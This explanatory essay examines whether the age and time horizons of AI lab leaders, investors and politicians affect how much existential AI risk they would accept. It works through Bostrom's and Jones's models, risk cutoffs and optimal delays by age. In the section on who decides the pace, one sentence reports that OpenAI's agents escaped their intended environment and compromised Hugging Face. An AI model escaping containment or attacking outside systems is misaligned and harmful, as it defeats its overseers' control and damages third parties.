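# How decision makers' age and time horizons affect their tolerance for AI risk

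## What is the claim about age, time horizons and AI risk?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, hope for large benefits, including cures for major diseases. Some of their own leaders and researchers also think it could cause a catastrophe. A fairly small number of laboratory leaders, investors and politicians decide how fast the work goes. They range in age from about forty to eighty and differ in how many years of life, career or office they have left. A person's time horizon is the part of the future in which they have a personal stake.

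The claim is that people with few years ahead of them will accept more risk to everyone's future. An 80-year-old has less life to lose in a catastrophe than a 40-year-old, and more reason to hurry towards any medical advances AI might bring. The risk in question is usually existential, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers are no longer the only people discussing such risks. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus.

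This claim contains several narrower ones. One is that, in purely selfish terms, a person with ten years left would do better if AI came sooner and at higher risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) defends roughly this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that, other things equal, the old and the sick should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and have time. A separate, psychological claim is that old people notice this interest and act on it. Bostrom does not assert that, and in a footnote he lists reasons why people's stated preferences may differ from their self-interest. They may hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is, love their grandchildren, care about generations not yet born, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

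The next claim is that what is true of people in general is also true of the people who run laboratories and governments. A further claim is that what those people want affects what happens, even though boards, rivals and voters constrain them. Arithmetic can largely settle the claim about self-interest, but testing the others requires observing real people.

### Life, career and financial horizons

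A life horizon is the number of years a person has left to live. A healthy 41-year-old founder who runs an AI laboratory can expect to live roughly forty more years. A career horizon is the number of years left in a post or profession. A 62-year-old senator who is not standing again may live another twenty years but has perhaps two left in office. A financial horizon is the time until money must go back to investors or until shareholders can sell. A fund that must repay its investors in six years has a six-year financial horizon, whatever its partners' ages.

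These time horizons can conflict inside one company. If the fund owns a large stake in the founder's laboratory, a founder with forty years of life ahead has to satisfy an investor with a six-year horizon. The senator's case is different because leaving politics weakens what economists call career concerns, the incentives that arise because present results affect a person's future jobs and pay. This is not obviously bad for the long term, since a senator who no longer needs votes or donations might stop caring, or might finally back an unpopular safeguard.

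Age is a decent guide only to the life horizon. The two are linked by the death rate (or mortality hazard), which is the probability that a person of a given age dies within the next year. Bostrom puts it at about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. It is many times higher at 80.

### Tolerance, perception and discounting

Risk tolerance is how large a chance of a bad outcome a person will accept for a given benefit. Risk perception is how likely or how bad the person believes that outcome to be. The claim about age concerns tolerance, but outsiders mostly see decisions, which depend on both.

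Suppose two senators vote against a bill to pause the training of larger AI models. One is 79 and ill. He thinks AI has a ten per cent chance of ending in catastrophe but accepts that risk because he hopes for a treatment. The other is 45 and would refuse even a one per cent chance, but she believes the true figure is one in ten thousand. Only his vote fits the claim. Good evidence of danger would probably change her vote but might well not change his. Other opponents of a pause have a third kind of reason. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

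Disagreements can mislead in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow AI development but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. As Lifland describes it, much of the gap is a factual disagreement, which can be understood without knowing either man's age. He reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

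Discounting means giving less weight to an outcome because it comes later. Some discounting is prudent, since a person may not live to see the outcome. Pure time preference is the discounting that remains after setting aside the chance of death. A man of 80 who takes $100 today over $130 in five years may have no pure time preference, because he may only be accounting for the chance that he dies before then. Impatience also doesn't necessarily make someone favour launching AI sooner. Someone who cares little about the far future also cares little about the extra centuries that AI medicine might add to a life, and Bostrom finds that discounting can favour a later launch for this reason.

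Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both used formal models to put numbers on acceptable danger from AI. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead with AI still looks better than not going ahead, under stated assumptions. Amodei dislikes treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what builders and governments do. That is a fair point, but although care lowers the risk, people still have to decide how low is low enough.

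The other term is the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom adopts it for his calculations. On that view, extinction is terrible because everyone now alive would die, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. But this holds for selfish people of any age, including the 41-year-old founder, since she too will die without some medical revolution. The claim about age also requires that the selfish old accept more risk than the selfish young.

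### Four ways a short life horizon could act

The most familiar of the four considerations is that older people have less to lose. A catastrophe tomorrow would take ten years from a person with ten left and forty from a person with forty. Suppose that AI, if it goes well, soon adds ten healthy years to either life. Counting only their own years, the person with ten left should accept any risk below 50 per cent, because a half chance of twenty years equals ten for certain. For the person with forty left, the cutoff is 20 per cent. Having less to lose therefore favours speed. This calculation assumes that a year is worth the same to both, but the old may value theirs more than the young suppose. Bostrom himself cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

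People with fewer years left also have less time to wait for AI's medical benefits, which gives them another reason to favour speed. Suppose that launching now carries a 20 per cent risk and that fifteen years of safety work would cut it to 2 per cent. Someone with forty years left should wait, because they can expect about 49 years of life by waiting and 40 if the launch is immediate. Someone with ten years left would die before the safer launch, so they can expect ten years by waiting and sixteen if the launch is immediate. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient may not live that long.

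A short time horizon favours launching superintelligent AI only if the risk is moderate. The If Anyone Builds It web page *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the sick and dying would themselves do better if humanity backed off, because medical research can continue without superintelligent AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 95 per cent, a person with ten years left can expect one more year of life from launching and ten from refusing. This disagreement is about how large the risk is, so evidence about ageing will not resolve it. Urgency about cures does not require a short horizon either. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer, yet the essay calls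 for slower progress.

The third possibility is that the benefits arrive too late for people with short horizons. Even if an AI system designed a drug next year, the drug would still need trials, approval and manufacture. Bostrom expects delays of this kind for medical advances that come from systems just short of human-level generality. If treatments take fifteen years to reach patients, a person with ten years left bears the risk and gains nothing. In the first example, that person's cutoff drops from 50 per cent to zero, while the person with forty years left still accepts any risk below 20 per cent. Here a short horizon favours caution, or indifference if the catastrophe would also come too late to affect that person. Even a perfectly selfish 80-year-old might therefore be more careful than a selfish 40-year-old, depending on how quickly treatments reach patients.

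The last consideration is the legacy motive, which is concern for what happens after one's own death, including to one's descendants and reputation. A grandmother with ten years left may favour caution because she cares a great deal about a grandchild with eighty. Bostrom agrees, but he adds that younger people love their parents and grandparents and may want AI sooner for their sake, so the two effects are "roughly a wash" across a whole population. Both effects still shrink the difference between ages that the claim predicts, because the first makes old people want AI later and the second makes young people want it sooner.

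Such concern can extend well beyond kin. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58, rejects Bostrom's case for haste partly because he cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. The effect of caring about reputation is harder to predict, since some leaders may want credit for averting a disaster and others for winning the race. Basu reports that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

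### Who decides the pace

In late 2026 the laboratories make most of the decisions about pace: when to start training a model, when to release it, whether to use it to help build the next one, and whether to stop for a while. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first, largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also paused launches, and it plans to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Funders affect pace less directly, by supplying or withholding money. Basu writes that in September OpenAI was reportedly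 seeking at least $30 billion from private investors while putting off a stock market listing. Anthropic listed its shares in November.

Governments can stop a release. In June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The US government has mostly let companies police their own safety during development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The deadlines that followed were the end of 2026 for an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and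 the end of January 2027 for reviews by independent board committees (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Which time horizon matters therefore depends on the decision, since a chief executive's life or career horizon may affect the date of a training run but has little to do with an export order.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from cases where life expectancy varies but little else does. Researchers might question the same people before and after a serious diagnosis, or compare people of the same age who have very different life expectancies. They would have to ask separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and how high a chance of one they would accept. If people with fewer years left accepted more risk at the same perceived odds, that would strongly support the claim. If they accepted the same or less,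 the claim would be seriously doubtful, even if the arithmetic behind it is sound.

Comparing 75-year-olds with 40-year-olds cannot by itself show whether time horizons affect tolerance for AI risk. Any gap might be a cohort effect, meaning that it comes from when people were born rather than how old they are, or it might reflect differences in knowledge. *Aging Congress Is Completely Ill-Equipped to Regulate AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some lawmakers complain their colleagues do not understand the technology. An elderly legislator who opposes regulation out of confusion is not knowingly accepting a risk.

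Even good evidence about the public may not apply to leaders, because leaders are a selected group. Founders of AI laboratories were probably unusually willing to take risks and unusually confident in the technology from the start. Those who find the danger intolerable can leave, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The people who stay therefore do not represent their age group well. Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a one per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, the difference in risk tolerance between leaders and the public could be much larger than any difference between old and young.

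Selection also makes age a worse measure of time horizon. A politician who still holds high office at 78 is probably healthier than most people of that age, and may plan for a longer future. Bostrom reasons that people whose lives are going badly can rationally accept more risk, which would make rich and comfortable leaders more careful than the average voter. He also mentions glory, profit and influence as private reasons to hurry, which hardly apply to retired survey respondents. These differences don't all bias the comparison in the same direction, so no simple adjustment will fix it.

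Studies of the public can still show whether a short time horizon changes anyone's attitude to risk. For leaders, what executives do as retirement approaches and how politicians vote once they have decided to leave office are more direct evidence, and what they say deserves less weight. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

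## How much AI risk would self-interest accept at different ages?

Imagine someone who cares only about their own remaining years and has to choose between launching very powerful AI today and never launching it. Write L0 for the years they can expect without AI and L1 for the years they can expect if AI succeeds. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching gives this person (1 − x) × L1 years on average, and refusing gives L0. The two are equal when

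x = 1 − L0/L1

and this is the person's risk cutoff.

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of L0 to L1. Someone who expects AI to turn 30 years into 40 has a cutoff of 25 per cent, and so does someone who expects it to turn three years into four. Having fewer years left therefore raises the cutoff only if AI would extend a short remaining life by a larger proportion than a long one. The choice is artificial, because people could also wait for safer AI, but it isolates what an older and a younger person each stand to lose.

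### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Bostrom writes the same rule in terms of death rates. A person whose death rate stays at m per year can expect 1/m more years. He calls the death rate m0 before AI and m1 after a successful launch, and he gives life before and after AI the quality weights q0 and q1. The cutoff becomes

x = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Without AI, he assumes people have 40 more years to live, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age of people alive today (a little over 30). With AI, he assumes rejuvenation treatments hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. With equal quality weights, the highest risk that self-interest would accept is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

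The cutoff is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years to the remaining 40, and the cutoff falls to 33 per cent. Quality of life then matters much more. If life after AI were twice as good as life now, the cutoff would be 67 per cent. If it were half as good, no risk would be acceptable, since 60 years at half quality count for only 30. With 1,400 years, the same changes in quality move the cutoff only between 94 and 99 per cent.

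Forty years of remaining life is an average, so the cutoff, meaning the highest risk of catastrophe a self-interested person would accept, varies with age. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life, the cutoff is 99.1 per cent for a person with 12 years left and 95.7 per cent for a person with 60. This fits Bostrom's view that older people should be more willing to launch, but the difference is small, and both people would launch at a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe.

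### The same AI at 40 and at 75

Smaller gains separate the ages much more. Take a 40-year-old with 40 years left and a 75-year-old with 12, which is about right for a rich country. Their cutoffs depend on how AI lengthens life:

| What successful AI does | Cutoff with 40 years left | Cutoff with 12 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 years straight away | 33% | 62.5% |
| Doubles remaining life | 50% | 50% |
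| Adds 20 years, but only for people still alive 30 years after launch | 19% | 12% |

If AI immediately adds 20 years to each person's life, the older person accepts almost twice the risk because they have fewer years to lose. If it instead doubles each person's remaining years, both accept the same risk, because each stands to gain as many years as they could lose.

For the delayed case, suppose that each person's death rate stays constant, at 1/40 a year for the younger and 1/12 for the older. The younger person then has a 47 per cent chance of being alive when the medicine arrives in 30 years, and the older has an 8 per cent chance. The promised 20 years are therefore worth 9.4 years on average to the younger person and 1.6 to the older. The cutoff is 9.4/49.4, or 19 per cent, for the younger person and 1.6/13.6, or 12 per cent, for the older, so the older person is now more cautious.

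The order reverses at a delay of about 21 years, where both have a cutoff of 23 per cent. On these assumptions, the person whose expected remaining years equal the delay would always accept the most risk. That person is close to 80 if the medicine takes ten years and in their early fifties if it takes 30. Real death rates climb with age, which makes the reversal sharper. A 40-year-old has a much better than even chance of living another 30 years, but hardly any 75-year-olds reach 105.

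Age has no fixed effect on how much AI risk a selfish person should accept. Self-interest would lead older leaders to accept more risk only if AI's medical benefits came soon and did not simply scale with the years a person has left.

Poor health could restore part of the expected difference. If the 75-year-old values a year in their current health at 0.6 of a year in full health, and AI would both restore full health and double the years left, the cutoff rises from 50 to 70 per cent. But the hospital study Bostrom cites suggests that most very old patients would value a year in their current health at much more than 0.6.

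### Growth, wealth and longer life in Jones's model

A selfish person might also want AI because it would make them richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for economic growth of 10 per cent a year, about five times the long-run American rate. He answers the question for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but the reasoning also works for one person.

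Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists model this with a parameter called gamma. When gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When gamma is above 1, well-being levels off towards a ceiling as consumption rises.

Jones sets the ceiling on well-being using what Americans will pay for safety. Estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. With gamma at 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. It is 6 at today's average, rises to 6.9 for someone who consumes ten times as much, and always stays below 7.

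Jones first lets AI run year by year, with each year bringing 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Running it for another year makes sense until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. This threshold is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A year of life starts out worth six years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With gamma at 2, it takes four and a half years, in which consumption rises by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold is five, which is below the starting value of six, so nobody should switch the AI on.

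His second model is a single now-or-never gamble. The cutoff has the same form as before, with total welfare in place of years:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI).

Jones assumes a 1 per cent death rate (a life expectancy of 100 years), a 1 per cent discount rate and ordinary growth of 2 per cent. With gamma at 2, a life spent at the utility ceiling would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth approaches the ceiling slowly, which reduces this value by 25, to 325. Growth of 10 per cent approaches it faster, for a value of 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite wealth tomorrow would raise welfare only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 per cent.

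Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The 350 becomes 7/0.015, or about 467, and welfare with AI is 458. The cutoff rises to 29 per cent.

| Gamma | Cutoff with 10% growth only | Cutoff with 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones explains the jump by saying that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". An extinction and a heart attack both end a life, and a person's chance of surviving the next 50 years depends only on the sum of the two risks. The ceiling on well-being limits what extra money can add, but extra years multiply whatever well-being a person has. That is why gamma makes an enormous difference in the growth column, but raising it from 2 to 3 makes hardly any once AI also extends life.

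In the 2023 version, giving future generations more weight oddly raised the cutoff with halved mortality above 90 per cent, even with gamma at 3. This happened because Jones had held the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also made the population grow faster forever. He revised the model before publishing it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* that the revised model discounts a person's own later years at one rate and the welfare of later generations at another. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years then justifies a risk of about 25 per cent if people discount their own future at 1 per cent a year. In the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones reports that this figure holds even when the discount rate for later generations falls to zero. For growth alone, he now gives a cutoff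 of 33 per cent with logarithmic utility and 2 per cent or less with gamma at 2 or 3.

Everyone in Jones's model has the same death rate, so the model does not distinguish between old and young people. With gamma at 2, the 2023 formula gives cutoffs of 5.6 per cent for the 40-year-old and 5.2 per cent for the 75-year-old if AI only raises growth. The older person has less to lose but also less time for growth to build up, and the two effects almost cancel. If AI also halves each person's death rate, the cutoffs rise to 40 and 49 per cent. The older person accepts somewhat more risk because the younger one's extra years are further off and so are discounted more.

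Wealth changes this calculation for the people who run laboratories and funds. Jones points out that the poor should be more willing than the rich to gamble on growth. Someone who already consumes ten times the American average is at 6.9 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited money would justify a risk of at most 1.4 per cent. Longer life would be worth proportionally as much to them as to anyone. Apart from power and glory, a very rich person's selfish interest in AI is therefore almost entirely in health and longevity, the benefits for which age can matter most.

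Temperament may have the opposite effect. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones remarks that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the model that means a lower gamma, though no one has measured gamma for these entrepreneurs. The right value for the public is also disputed. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York infers a gamma of about 0.3 to 0.8 from studies of how the value people put on their lives rises with income. When gamma is below 1, utility has no ceiling, and growth alone could justify very large gambles.

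The ceiling may also be too low. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's objection that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics, so new products may keep raising the best life that money can buy. If AI invents many such products, Jones's low cutoffs for growth should be higher.

Someone with a high cutoff, who would accept a 25 per cent risk if the only alternative were no AI at all, can still have good reason to pay heavily to reduce that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the value of a life fell in proportion to the years left, which is contestable, avoiding the same risk would be worth about $30,000 to the 75-year-old.

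### Would the extra years come, and what would they be worth?

The high cutoffs all depend on AI making lives much longer. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy because the death rate never changes with age. Real adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would add only about seven or eight years to a life. With seven extra years and no discounting, the 40-year-old's cutoff is about 15 per cent. To double life expectancy, AI would have to stop death rates from rising as people age, which is close to what Bostrom assumes.

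Bostrom's figure is so large that doubting it does not lower the cutoff very far. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that successful AI leads to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise it adds nothing. The 40-year-old can still expect 53.6 more years if AI succeeds, and should accept up to a 25 per cent risk of immediate death. The 75-year-old should accept up to 54 per cent. Few people would take these bets, which is some evidence that people do not decide by expected years alone.

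People may value a 1,000th year of life less than a 50th, and discounting is one way to allow for this. At 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the highest risk a 40-year-old would accept for a 1,400-year life falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and a 75-year-old's falls from 99 to 73. Most of the centuries then add almost nothing to the calculation, and the difference between the ages grows from two percentage points to 29. The claim that older people should accept more risk is therefore stronger if people care less about distant years.

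Another way is to value each additional year less than the one before, whenever it comes. If the value of the time ahead grows with its square root, so that four times the years are worth twice as much, the cutoffs for 1,400 years are 83 and 91 per cent. For 20 extra years they are 18 and 39 per cent, well below the original 33 and 62.5. If the square root applies to the whole of a life, including the years already lived, the cutoffs for 20 extra years are 29 and 60 per cent, because the years that a catastrophe would destroy also come late in life and lose value along with the years that AI would add. Bostrom concludes that high risks often remain worth accepting even with such diminishing returns.

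At the end of the 2023 paper, Jones raises a different doubt about his model, which treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population because each individual faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs. Lashkari also asks in his slides whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of all individuals.

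Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people can partly or even fully make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but nothing makes up for the extinction of everyone. This is a good objection to using Jones's 25 per cent cutoff as a guide for governments. It has less force against the cutoff as an account of pure self-interest, which excludes concern for descendants. A person who cares about nobody else loses just as much by dying of a heart attack as by dying in an extinction.

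### Why other economists accept far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much lower tolerances for AI that could take over human work and decisions. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and gamma is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. With gamma at 2, the limit falls to about one in 87,000.

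Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower than Jones's partly because successful AI in their model makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, and longer lives were what pushed his cutoffs above 25 per cent. But their limit is also far below Jones's 1.9 to 4.9 per cent for growth alone, even though they assume three times as much growth. This is because they set well-being to zero at the level of consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With gamma at 1.5, such people already have 99.5 per cent of the greatest possible well-being, so even unlimited wealth would add almost nothing to it.

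That starting point implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, which is hard to believe. Jones uses six, based on what people actually pay for safety. He also notes that American living standards are only around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people do survive. Keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth, discounting and gamma but valuing a year of life at six years' consumption raises the cutoff from 0.28 to about 16 per cent. The 0.28 per cent is a poor estimate of what a self-interested person would accept, though their warning that safety research gets too little money may well be right, and Jones agrees with it.

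Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few political leaders and laboratory chiefs will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". This is an impression from their public lives, not a measurement. If it is right, it matters a great deal, because lowering gamma from 1.5 to 1, which makes utility logarithmic, raises the cutoff in their main case to 45 per cent. With Jones's value for a year of life, the same change raises it from 16 to 59 per cent. By comparison, the 35-year age gap between the 40-year-old and the 75-year-old moved the cutoff for growth by less than half a percentage point.

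## How long would people of different ages wait for safer AI?

Many people who worry about AI want to delay its launch until it is safer rather than give it up forever. Selfish people aged 40 and 75 would both accept almost any odds for a 1,400-year life, but they would disagree sharply about when to launch.

### A rule for waiting

Suppose safety research steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe. Someone who waits another year improves the odds that the launch succeeds, but might die before it happens. Let P be the risk today, d the amount by which it will fall over the next year, and m the person's death rate. Launching now gives them a 1 − P chance of reaching the world after a successful launch. Waiting a year gives them (1 − m) × (1 − P + d). Ignoring the tiny product of m and d, waiting is better when

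d/(1 − P) > m.

A selfish person should therefore keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, exceeds their death rate. The size of the prize doesn't affect the decision, because this version of the rule places no value on life before the launch.

If a risk starts at 20 per cent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 per cent a year, it initially falls by 2 percentage points a year. The chance of success is initially 80 per cent, so the left side of the rule starts at 2.5 per cent. Anyone with a lower death rate than that should wait. At a death rate of 0.25 per cent (about age 40), the wait lasts about 21 years, by which time the risk is 2.4 per cent. At 1.6 per cent (the mid-sixties), it lasts about four years. At 5.5 per cent (about age 80), the person launches immediately, at the full 20 per cent risk.

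These waits are overestimates, because people's risk of dying rises as they age during the wait. If death rates double every eight years, the 21-year wait falls to between 11 and 12 years, and the four-year wait to about two.

The official American death rates are slightly lower. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives yearly rates of 0.22 per cent at age 40, 1.27 per cent at 65 and 4.6 per cent at 80. The rates for men are 0.29, 1.57 and 5.4 per cent, so the example's rates for the two older ages are really those for men. The rate for the whole population rises 21-fold between 40 and 80, doubling about every nine years on average, though it rises more slowly in the forties.

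| Age | Death rate in the example | Wait if that rate never changes | Wait if it doubles every eight years | Wait at actual US rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25% | 21 years | 11–12 years | 14 years |
| 65 | 1.6% | 4 years | 2 years | 3–4 years |
| 80 | 5.5% | none | none | none |

At American death rates, a selfish person stops wanting any delay at about 74, when the rate passes 2.5 per cent. A rich and healthy 75-year-old may well have the death rate of someone several years younger, and so still want a short delay. The life table also uses death rates from 2024, and ordinary medical progress would make everyone's preferred delay a little longer.

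The same table shows how much each person loses under someone else's preferred date. These are the chances of living to see the launch and surviving it:

| Launch date | Aged 40 now | Aged 65 now | Aged 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (20% risk) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In 4 years (13% risk) | 86% | 82% | 69% |
| In 14 years (5% risk) | 91% | 70% | 20% |

Launching now or in four years makes little difference to the 65-year-old. The 80-year-old would lose most of their chance if the launch came on the 40-year-old's preferred date, while the 40-year-old would lose 11 points if it came on the 80-year-old's. If self-interest makes anyone push hard on timing, it should be the very old.

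Counting the years that people live while they wait adds about one year to the 40-year-old's delay if success brings 1,400 years of life. The effect is much larger if AI would add fewer years. With constant death rates, a person with 40 years left would wait three or four months for AI that brings a 1,400-year life, but 11 years for AI that adds only 20 years. A person with 12 years left would not wait in either case.

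### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom's basic timing model uses the same parts, including the years before launch. He keeps the 1,400 years of life with AI and the 40 without it, which means that everyone's death rate is 2.5 per cent a year until launch. He then looks for the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent and just under a year if it falls by 99 per cent. Very slow progress favours an early launch because people keep dying while they wait and gain almost no safety, while very fast progress does so because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay grows from zero at a starting risk of 5 per cent to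 eight months at 20 per cent and almost 14 years at 80 per cent.

Eight months is oddly short compared with the 14 years that a 40-year-old would wait in the example above, where the starting risk is the same and safety improves at nearly the same speed. Almost all of the difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom uses an annual rate of 2.5 per cent, which is the rate for a 74-year-old American. Death rates in his model never rise with age, so they have to be high from the start to give people an average of 40 more years. Real people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next ten.

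Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that death rate, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. This is an overestimate, because the people now alive would age during the delay and their death rate would rise. Still, his short delays seem to fit the interests of people in their seventies much better than those of the average person alive today.

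Discounting the future can shorten or lengthen the wait. If AI makes life longer but no better, people who discount more heavily wait longer, because the extra centuries matter less to them. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, discounting turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait.

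The effect reverses if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person then wants it sooner. In the extreme case, where the years before launch hardly count, the discount rate is added to the death rate in the waiting rule. A 40-year-old who discounts at 3 per cent then has an effective rate of about 3.2 per cent and launches immediately in the 20 per cent example, as a perfectly patient 77-year-old would. Differences in patience could therefore matter as much as differences in age.

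Bostrom also tries giving later years less value than earlier ones, which lengthens most delays modestly. With this discounting, if life is twice as good after launch, the starting risk is 20 per cent or more, and safety progress is 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is still when the remaining risk is between 18 and 22 per cent.

### Why a short pause could suit everyone

Safety work will probably progress faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects it to go fastest after developers reach the capability for superintelligence but before they fully deploy it, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In his standard case, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 20 or 50 per cent when the capability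 arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the 25 per cent phase ends. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then take more time over full deployment.

Bostrom doesn't calculate the wait by age, but it can be calculated from the waiting rule. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and American death rates, an 80-year-old would want a pause of about four months, a 65-year-old 1.3 years and a 40-year-old a little over six years. The 80-year-old, who wanted no delay when safety improved steadily, would wait here because safety improves quickly at first. A leader of any age who refused a pause of a few months would need a reason other than having few years left to live, such as doubt about the danger or fear of a rival.

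These results depend on the burst of safety progress happening, and on rates that Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. He also finds that it can be better to rush towards the capability so that the burst starts sooner. If the capability would otherwise take five years, with slow safety progress on the way and a risk of 20 per cent, the best choice in his model is to get there immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. I think this is the shakiest result in the paper, because a rushed system might be more dangerous, and people who have raced to build something may not be willing to stop.

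He also thinks a pause could itself be dangerous. It could drive the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects, or let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead time to take precautions. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, less than the 1.3-year delay that is often optimal in his model.

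Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. This is the opposite of the fear that old leaders will rush. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it if a single company or international body controlled the launch.

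A fixed launch date is also a crude plan if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, developers launch early when tests go well and wait when they go badly. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if decision makers act on the results.

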